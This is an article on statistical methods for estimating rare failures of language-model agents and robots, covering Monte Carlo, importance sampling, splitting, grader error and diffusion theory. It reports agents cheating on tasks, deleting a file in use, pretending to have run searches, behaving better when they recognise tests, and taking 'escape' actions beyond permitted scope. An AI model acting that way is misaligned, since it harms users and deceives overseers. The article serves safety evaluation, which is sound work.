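# Estimating Rare Failures of Language-Model Agents in Physical and Software Environments

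## Rare failures of language-model agents and how their probability is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results go back to the model before it chooses again. Such agents edit files, call web services and move robots. Ordinary testing reveals many of their failures, but some are so rare that a developer can run thousands of tests without seeing one and then release an agent that will do serious damage once people have run it many millions of times. Estimating how often such failures will happen is a problem in rare-event estimation, a branch of statistics that developed in physics, finance and manufacturing for systems quite unlike language models.

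### From a token to an effect in the world

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the model "never acts on its own" and relies on the harness, the non-learned code around it, to carry out actions. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a model becomes an agent when it can emit text in a prescribed format that names an action, which engineers call a tool call. The harness executes the action, adds the output to the running record, and queries the model again, until the model returns a response that contains no tool call. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found this cycle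 to be the most common design.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. In a standard harness, such a run goes roughly as follows. The model emits the tokens of a command that lists the cache by size, and the harness runs the command and returns the listing as text. The model then emits the tokens of a deletion command, including the file name. The disk changes only when the harness passes this command to the operating system, which deletes the file.

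The model samples each token at random, so runs with exactly the same input can end differently. Suppose the model is about to write a file name, and it gives probability 0.9999 to the first token of an abandoned file's name and 0.0001 to the first token of the name of the file in use. Then about one in ten thousand runs that reach this point will go wrong.

Robots can work the same way. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot motions. *VLATest* (2024) describes a loop in which the model predicts one or more action tokens, the robot performs the motion, and the camera supplies a new image, repeating until the robot finishes the task or runs out of steps. An action detokenizer, as *ReconVLA* (2025) calls it, converts the tokens into an executable movement. The model in *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues,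 2025) instead writes its actions directly as text. In either design, sampling one different token can make the gripper open too early.

A language model can also work one level higher, calling whole robot skills, such as navigating or grasping, as tools. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, using the same loop as coding agents, with one tool call per turn. They note that a software command returns an exit code showing whether it worked, but no such code shows whether a closed gripper is holding the cup. Somebody therefore has to build a check for this before anyone can count failures.

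A trajectory is the full record of one run's observations, tokens, actions and environment states, in order. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of every token and every environment response, each given what came before. A failure is a set of trajectories, and its probability p is the sum of their probabilities. This sum has too many terms to compute directly, so p has to be estimated by sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and therefore about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

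### Failures in percent and failures in millionths

A modest sample is enough to measure some failures. The build-cache run comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the security startup made public in December 2026. One of the tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its Claude Opus 5.5 and, at the high end of the ranking, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

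The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw attempts to cheat at similar rates in its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports attempts in 12.6% of test runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each trajectory and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. Since the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

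These numbers are all inexact. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, from a test that repeated each variant of a scenario five times. More runs would make the estimates more precise.

That remedy stops being practical when the failure rate is one in a million. A test campaign of 10,000 runs then has about a 1% chance of containing even one failure, while a service that performs ten million runs a day will produce about ten daily. Yang and colleagues note that a single trajectory can delete a production database or make an irreversible payment, and that with a billion users running agents, even odds of one in a billion can yield many such failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect rare failures. Freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and later training makes those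 outputs improbable.

Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for measuring rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999%. Over a million queries, a model with the first accuracy would fail about 1,000 times and a model with the second about 10 times, but on a test of a few hundred questions the two would usually look the same.

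### Direct Monte Carlo

Direct Monte Carlo is the plain method. Run the agent N times, independently, under the reference distribution (a stated mix of inputs, model sampling and environment noise, whose choice is a question of its own), and report the fraction of runs that fail:

estimate of p = (number of failures) / N

Each run is in effect the toss of a very lopsided coin, so the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For rare failures the absolute size of the error is a poor guide: an error of 0.0001 is negligible if p is 5% and useless if p is one in a million. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

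relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. That means about 2,300 independent runs at Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1%, and about 12,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%. These are large numbers for long tasks, but a well-funded laboratory can manage them. At p = 10⁻⁶, the same precision requires 10⁸ runs. Kim and colleagues consider a similar case, with p = 10⁻⁵ and a standard error of 10⁻⁶, and calculate that it requires 10⁷ runs.

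If a run on a robot lasts one minute, 10⁸ runs would take one robot 190 years. Software agents can run in parallel, but at ten cents a run, testing one version of the model for one kind of failure would cost ten million dollars.

Stopping after far fewer than 1/p runs, where p is the true probability of failure per run, gives an estimate that is either zero or far too high. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and the budget is 100,000 runs. There is about a 90% chance that no run fails. The estimate is then zero, and so is the standard error, because the usual formula calculates it from the estimate. If any run does fail, the estimate is at least ten times too high.

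A developer may not need an estimate, only assurance that p lies below some limit. Runs without a failure can supply it. If the failure probability is p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives N ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. To lower the upper bound to 10⁻⁶, a developer needs about three million runs without a failure.

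| Failure probability p | Runs for a 10% relative standard error | Failure-free runs for a 95% upper bound of p |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9,900 | about 300 |
| 10⁻³ | about 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 1 million | about 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 100 million | about 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 100 billion | about 3 billion |

The right-hand column understates how much testing is likely to be needed, because it assumes that no run fails. A single failure raises the requirement from three million runs to about 4.7 million. An agent whose true failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁶ will almost always fail at least once in three million runs, and an agent ten times safer than that still has about a one in four chance of doing so. An agent therefore has to be far safer than the limit to pass reliably.

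### Two ways to need fewer runs

Both of the main remedies arrange for failures to occur more often in the sample, and then correct for having done so.

Importance sampling draws runs from an altered distribution, the proposal q, under which failures are commoner, and gives each run a weight that undoes the alteration. With P for the original distribution,

p = E_q[1(failure) × P/q]

Here 1(failure) equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other, and E_q is the average over runs drawn from q. The identity holds because q cancels when q × (P/q) is summed over all failing trajectories, which leaves the sum of P over those trajectories, or p. It requires only that q give some probability to every failing trajectory that P can produce. Yang and colleagues alter the model itself, so the weight is a product over the tokens of the run, with each token contributing its original probability divided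 by its altered one. Kim and colleagues instead alter the mix of test questions, so the weight is the question's original probability divided by its altered one. Suppose that one run in ten fails under q, and that every failing trajectory is 100,000 times likelier under q than under P. Each failure then has weight 10⁻⁵, the average, p, is 10⁻⁶, and 900 runs give a relative error of 10%. Direct Monte Carlo needs 10⁸ runs for the same relative error.

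Splitting leaves the agent's probabilities alone and divides the road to the failure into stages. Choose events A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ such that a run can reach each one only by way of the one before, with Aₘ the failure itself. Then

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁)

where P(A₂ | A₁) is the probability that a run reaches A₂ given that it has reached A₁. In the build cache, A₁ might be that the agent lists another team's files, A₂ that it goes on to begin a deletion command in their directory, and A₃ that it deletes the file in use. One starts a batch of runs, notes what fraction reaches A₁, drops the others, and copies the survivors from the point they have reached. Each copy continues with fresh random draws towards A₂, and so on. The product of the fractions estimates p. In practice the stages often come from a score function, a number meant to show how close a partial run is to the failure,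 with a rising series of thresholds. Six stages that each let through one run in ten multiply to 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, where the stages are independent and all survivors of a stage have the same prospects, about 5,400 partial runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, bring the relative error to 10%.

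## What the probability of a failure refers to

The p in these formulas is undefined without a reference distribution from which runs are drawn, a time span over which a failure counts, and a test that decides whether a run failed. Suppose a developer reports that an agent wrongly deletes a file "once in a million". This could mean once per million commands, whole tasks or days of operation. The runs could involve tidy build caches or caches full of abandoned files, and the count might or might not include deletions that the operating system blocked. The agent's failure probability differs between these readings, sometimes by several powers of ten.

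### Inputs, tokens and environment

Chance enters a run in three places. Inputs vary, because users ask for different things in different words. The model samples its tokens at random. The environment varies too: a web service times out, another program changes a file, a cup slips in a robot's gripper. Write D for the distribution of inputs and p(x) for the probability that a run starting from input x fails, given the randomness of tokens and environment. Then

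p = E_D[p(x)]

which is the average of p(x) over inputs drawn from D.

Agents with the same average failure probability can behave differently. Suppose one agent fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on every input, while another always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest. Both have p = 10⁻⁶. A user who retries a failed task will almost certainly succeed with the first agent and will fail again with the second. A tester who repeated one input many times would eventually see the first agent fail, but would have to try many different inputs to find the second agent's failures.

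Real models lie between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Llama, most of the requests therefore had a small but nonzero p(x) that a single answer would not have revealed. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

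The wording of the input mattered just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. A failure probability measured on one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often users will encounter failures.

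### Greedy decoding and truncated sampling

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes the model's own randomness. If the environment is also deterministic, p(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is the share of inputs on which the agent fails. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* so that their probabilities depend only on an artificial distribution of prompts, which they do not present as an estimate of real use.

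In practice, greedy output still varies. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can change the last digits of the sum. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one is chosen. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's predictions when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they reran the texts alone, nothing changed. The arithmetic is repeatable for a given batch, so the randomness comes from which other requests arrive at the same time and is therefore part of the environment.

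Such changes accumulate over a long output, since one different token changes the input for every later token. Before retraining the model to reduce the effect, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of its answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems across the twelve was 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

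An agent's behavior also varies with its surroundings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating a benchmark of 500 tasks ten times for each configuration. Even at temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, a spread they attribute to the software that runs the model and to the environment. A thousand identical runs at temperature zero on an idle test server may therefore reveal little more about rare failures than one run would, while on a busy production server the agent will take paths that never occurred in the test.

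Truncated sampling raises a different difficulty because it can remove a token that would lead to a failure. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, sets the rest to exactly zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Yuan and colleagues used a total of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7, which further favours likely tokens. If the agent that is about to name a file for deletion gives the first token of the wrong name a probability of 0.0001, a temperature of 0.7 alone cuts this to about two in a million. Top-p sampling at 0.95 cuts it to zero, because the right token alone has more than 95% of the probability.

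This does not make the agent safe, because the sampler would have kept both tokens if the wrong one's probability had been 0.06 and the right one's 0.94. Rescaling also raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so truncation can make a failure more probable if it consists entirely of fairly likely tokens. The sampling settings are therefore part of the reference distribution. An estimate calculated from the model's raw token probabilities describes a different agent from the one that runs with top-p sampling. Similarly, if the altered model's sampler in importance sampling truncates a token that the real agent can still produce, the estimate omits every failure that includes that token at that step, with no sign of the omission in the results.

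### Past conversations as a stand-in for future ones

For a developer about to release a model, the relevant reference distribution is future use, which nobody can sample yet. OpenAI substitutes recent use of the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues randomly sample user messages from real ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write a reply to replace the old model's. A language-model grader then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real replies from the new model to test the forecast.

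The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample leaves out business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper in June, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 messages would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. It adds that tail errors can be "roughly 10x larger". The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which fits that description, concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.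 They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, but before looking at the production measurements.

The usefulness of the forecasts depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI's usual test relies on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, while the usual test did so in 7. A cruder alternative, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on the average score chosen in advance. It beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the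 ones a developer most needs to know about.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which let them separate the error caused by changes in what users wrote from the error caused by imperfect replay. The first mattered less than they had expected. If the replay had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that most of the mismatch arose because they generated replies with different software from the production system, though tool responses are also hard to reproduce. Still, when they replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Misbehaviour rates also drifted from week to week while a single model was in service, and in the median category this drift exceeded the change from one model to the next.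 Some of the drift may reflect updates to OpenAI's instructions to the model, but whatever the cause, a failure rate should be reported with the date it was measured.

Real conversations have another advantage over written tests, because models can often recognise a test and may then behave better. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

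OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 conversations, the number drawn from each of the three earlier releases, contains one case on average. The paper sets a higher threshold, about 0.003% or 1 in 35,000, for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour that common should appear about 20 times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers assumed they would need at least ten cases to notice it, and the chance of getting fewer is about 0.5%. The method has these limits because its simulation is direct Monte Carlo on a well-chosen reference distribution.

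### From single prompts to a whole deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get past such limits by extrapolation. If a model answers n prompts once each, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

If a million prompts each carry an independent 10⁻⁶ risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Often, though, the riskiest few prompts contribute most of the total risk, and a test set of a thousand is unlikely to contain the riskiest prompt in a million. Evaluators must therefore infer that prompt's risk from the riskiest prompts in the test set.

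Let Q(n) be the level of risk that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues measure p(x) for every test prompt, keep the ten highest values, and convert each to the score −ln(−ln p(x)). They then fit a straight line between this score and the logarithm of n, and extend the line to larger n. Their justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, according to which the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They assume the shape called Gumbel. In terms of risk, the straight line means

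−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where the fit determines the positive constants C and k. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula has it shrink by a third again with every further factor of ten. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.002, and one in 100,000 should exceed 0.017.

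"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its forecasts on Claude models, using generated prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, most experiments defined failure as producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. Forecasts of the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, made from 100 to 1,000 test prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts. For the probability of at least one failure in up to 500,000 prompts, forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

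With an error of that size, a developer can still tell a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but cannot show that an agent meets a strict limit. The line also depends on only ten prompts and assumes that deployment will bring more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of prompt, and they note that attackers adapt. They did not test agents on long tasks, where risk also depends on the length of the run.

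### The time span

Call the probability that a run fails at a given step, if it has not failed already, the hazard h. The run survives one step with probability 1 − h and T steps with probability (1 − h)ᵀ, so the probability of a failure within T steps is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If the probability of failure per step is h = 10⁻⁶ and a run has T = 1,000 steps, the probability of failure per run is 0.0009995, or about 10⁻³. The probability per run is close to hT as long as it is small.

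Hazards are rarely constant. An agent that reads files for 999 steps and issues a single deletion command may carry its entire risk in that one step. If h_t is the hazard at step t, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

which is close to the sum of the hazards when they are small. A test that stops after 100 steps can miss a dangerous step 500 altogether.

Hazards also differ between tasks, which can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose that one task in a thousand has a hazard of 10⁻³ per step and the others have none. The average hazard at the first step is 10⁻⁶. If we assumed that it stayed constant, we would predict failures in almost 10% of runs of 100,000 steps. The true figure is 0.1%, because only one task in a thousand can fail, and nearly all runs of such tasks fail early.

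Most runs also end for other reasons. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task. Each attempt can end the run in approved completion, in a safe stop, or in an "escape", an action with an effect outside what the operator permitted. Otherwise the agent tries again until it has used up its budget of K attempts. Let e be the hazard of an escape and h now the hazard of the run ending in any way. If both are constant, the probability of an escape within the budget is

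(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

When the hazards vary, the probability of an escape is the sum, over all attempts, of the probability that the run reaches that attempt multiplied by the hazard of an escape there. Bouke gives an example with ten attempts in which escape and completion are equally likely at each attempt. If both hazards are 0.01, the probability of an escape is 0.092. If both are 0.10, it is 0.446. The ratio of the two hazards is the same in both cases, so the ratio alone does not determine the probability of an escape.

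Under this formula, if the escape hazard is 10⁻⁶ and the agent has a 1% chance of finishing the task at each attempt, the probability of an escape is about 10⁻⁴ however large the budget, because the agent finishes after about a hundred attempts on average. If the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, the probability is 10⁻³ for a budget of 1,000 attempts and 10⁻² for 10,000. The share of impossible tasks in the reference distribution can therefore affect this probability more than the hazard does. Bouke calculates from developers' published figures that one kind of forbidden behaviour, coordination between agents outside their permitted scope, was about 47 times as common on tasks that agents never solved as on tasks they solved.

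The escape hazard is the probability that the agent attempts something forbidden multiplied by the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, the environment allowed a forbidden effect. A rate measured in a locked-down test system may therefore greatly underestimate the rate in a permissive one, even if the agent behaves identically in both.

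Runs that exhaust their budget need separate treatment because nobody knows how they would have ended. Bouke examined 102 agent-safety evaluations, and 79 of them recorded such runs simply as failures to complete the task. An agent that knows its budget may also act differently as the budget runs out, so a failure rate measured with a budget of 50 attempts may not hold for 500. When there are several agents, the probability that at least one fails also depends on whether they fail independently. If one agent escapes with probability F, at least one of N independent agents escapes with probability 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. Agents that share a model and an environment may fail together, in which case the probability can lie anywhere from F to NF.

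### The test for failure

Someone must also decide which runs count as failures. For the build cache, a failure could be any attempt to delete a file in use or only a successful deletion, and a program can check for either. Identifying harm or deception usually requires judgement, and developers increasingly use language-model graders for this. Angell and colleagues had a grader score answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A cutoff of 0.5 would have defined a different event with a higher probability.

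A grader also makes mistakes, and the rarer the failure, the more they matter. Let r be the share of real failures that it flags, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who estimate how often Pinterest's users see forbidden content, write the measured rate as

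measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If the false-alarm rate f and the failure probability p are both 10⁻³, about half of all flags are false. If p is 10⁻⁶ and f is still 10⁻³, a million runs contain on average one real failure and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about 999 of every 1,000 flags are false. The measured failure rate is then about 1,000 times the true rate, and it would barely change if the agent never failed.

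The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's simulation. Some of its categories have measured rates of about 4 per 100,000 replies, but a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 10 per 100,000 even if every reply were harmless. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so close agreement between forecast and outcome shows that they can predict what the graders will flag, but is weaker evidence about how often the model actually misbehaves.

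Statisticians have a standard correction for known error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders. It solves the equation above for p:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works well for common failures, but for very rare ones it requires knowing f more precisely than is feasible. Estimating p = 10⁻⁶ to within 10% requires knowing f to within 10⁻⁷. If f is 10⁻³, measuring it that precisely takes about 10¹¹ runs known to be harmless, a thousand times as many runs as direct Monte Carlo would need with a perfect grader.

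Grading each flagged run again would probably not remove enough false alarms, because a grader's repeated judgements are far from independent. If its mistakes were independent, two gradings would both be wrong about a harmless run with probability 10⁻⁶, and three with probability 10⁻⁹, which would solve the problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge the same answers ten times each. On the half of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgements held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, which corresponds to correlations between 0.93 and 0.50. If correlations like these held for false alarms at f = 10⁻³, a second grading would repeat the mistake between 50% and 93% of the time. It would remove at most half of the false alarms, and the developer needs to remove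 nearly all of them.

People can do better because they need to read only the flagged runs. A million runs yield about 1,000 flags, which a small team can check in days. When a measured rate rises unexpectedly at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues have the grader relabel the same sample, and they send human experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate. The work grows with the precision required. At p = 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10% requires 100 real failures, which would be scattered among 100,000 flags.

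Reviewing flagged runs does not reveal failures that the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader for agents that handle customer transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. It reported no defects in one set of conversations, but a rate of zero from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people independently label some of the runs. Labelling a random sample of unflagged runs will not help much when p is 10⁻⁶, because the sample will almost certainly contain no failures. A developer can instead stage failures and count how many the grader catches, but the resulting value of r holds only for real failures that resemble the staged ones.

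## Rare-event methods for systems that move continuously

Once a developer has chosen a definition of failure, a time span and a reference distribution, the remaining obstacle is the amount of sampling required. Chemists, physicists and climate scientists faced this obstacle long before language-model agents existed, in systems whose state moves continuously, such as a folding protein or an ocean current that might collapse. For such systems, mathematicians know a good deal about when importance sampling and splitting reduce the work and when they increase it.

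### Diffusions

The standard model is a diffusion, which obeys

dX = b(X) dt + √ε dW

Here X is the state, which may be a single position or the positions of thousands of atoms. The drift b(X) is the velocity the state would have without noise. W is Brownian motion, the running sum of many tiny, independent Gaussian shocks, and ε is the strength of the noise. A computer simulates the equation in short time steps of length h. At each step it adds b(X)h to the state, plus a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance εh.

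In a much simplified example, a drone hovers in a corridor whose walls are one metre to either side of the middle. X is the drone's position in metres from the middle. The autopilot steers it back faster the further it strays, with b(X) = −X, and gusts supply the noise. With ε = 0.05, the drone typically deviates from the middle by about 16 centimetres. The drone fails if it touches either wall within T seconds.

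### The cheapest path to failure

For the drone to follow a particular path φ(t), the gusts must supply the difference between the path's velocity φ′ and the drift b(φ). Large Gaussian shocks are improbable in a precise way: a shock of size s and variance v has a density proportional to exp(−s²/2v). Multiplying these densities over all the time steps gives the path a probability of roughly exp(−cost/ε), where

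cost(φ) = ½ ∫ |φ′(t) − b(φ(t))|² dt

When ε is small, even a slightly costlier path is far less probable, so almost all failures follow the cheapest one. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell turned this into a theorem. For small noise,

p ≈ exp(−I/ε)

where I is the cost of the cheapest path that starts where the system starts and reaches the failure in time. More exactly, −ε ln p approaches I as ε approaches zero.

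If the drone has plenty of time, its most likely path to a wall is the autopilot's return path run backwards, with φ′ = φ. The gusts have to supply a push of 2φ, half to cancel the autopilot and half to move the drone outwards. The path's total action is 1, so p should fall as exp(−1/ε). Dupuis, Spiliopoulos and Zhou (2013) simulated this equation in *Escaping from an attractor*. For T = 10, they estimated p at 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ with ε = 0.07 and 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ with ε = 0.05, a ratio of about 270. The formula predicts about 300. It is much less accurate for p itself, giving 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 0.05, about 34 times too low. This is because the theorem gives the exponent but not the factor in front, which here grows with the length of the run.

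The path to failure that requires the least noise can also differ from the paths that failures take at realistic noise levels. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues, 2026) used a model with about 10,000 variables to study the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat between the hemispheres. The path to collapse that required the least noise began with a circular detour that the average simulated collapse did not make.

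Direct Monte Carlo needs a number of runs proportional to 1/p, so the formula implies that this number grows exponentially as the noise weakens. *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (Gao, 2025) derives this result. Halving ε roughly squares p, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ becomes about 10⁻⁸.

### Changing the drift

One proposal for importance sampling adds to the drift the push that the noise would otherwise have to supply along the most likely path to failure. *Genealogical particle analysis of rare events* (Del Moral and Garnier, 2005) illustrates this with a random walk of n steps, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The walk fails if it ends at or above a. Its most likely path to failure is a straight line, so the proposal adds a/n to every step, and half of the runs then fail. A run that ends at X has weight exp(−aX/n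 + a²/2n), the density of its steps under the original walk divided by their density under the altered one.

With 100 steps and a = 50, p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The proposal adds 0.5 to each step, and about 570 weighted runs give a relative error of 10%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 350 million runs to reach the same error.

In a diffusion, if u is the added push, the weight of a run is

exp(−(1/√ε) ∫ u dW − (1/2ε) ∫ |u|² dt)

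where W is the Brownian motion that drives the altered run. For the drone, u = 2X, so the altered drift is +X and the simulated drone steers towards the nearer wall. Dupuis and colleagues tried this proposal. For T = 2.5, the relative error of a single weighted run was about 1 at every noise level, so 100 runs would bring it down to 10%. At ε = 0.05, where p was 6.9 × 10⁻⁹, direct Monte Carlo would need about 14 billion.

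The same proposal failed badly on longer runs. For T = 18 and ε = 0.20, the drone touches a wall in about a fifth of all runs. The relative error of a single direct run is 2, and that of a weighted run was 179, so the proposal needed about 8,000 times as many runs as direct sampling for the same accuracy. For T = 18, it still needed fewer runs than direct sampling only at the weakest noise, ε = 0.05.

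This happens because a run's weight grows exponentially with the time it takes to fail. For this drone, the weight formula simplifies to exp(τ − 1/ε), where τ is the time at which the run touches a wall. At ε = 0.20, a run that fails after two seconds has a weight of 0.05, while one that stays near the middle and fails after 18 seconds has a weight of about 440,000. The probability of staying near the middle until time τ falls roughly as e^(−τ), but the squared weight grows as e^(2τ), so the variance grows exponentially with T. Dupuis and colleagues fixed this with a drift that, near the middle, also depends on the time remaining.

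A drift towards one kind of failure can miss another. Suppose the random walk fails if it ends at or above 50 or at or below −50. The second threshold doubles p, but if the proposal still adds 0.5 to each step, a run will reach −50 with a probability of about 10⁻²³ and would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁶. No sample of practical size will contain such a run, so the estimate settles at half the true value while its reported error shrinks as runs accumulate. This cannot happen with only the upper threshold, because no failing run then weighs more than 4 × 10⁻⁶. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, traces guarantees of this kind to the convexity of the failure set, and a two-sided failure set is not convex. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* recommends mixing several altered distributions.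 Here, half of the runs could add 0.5 to each step and the other half subtract it.

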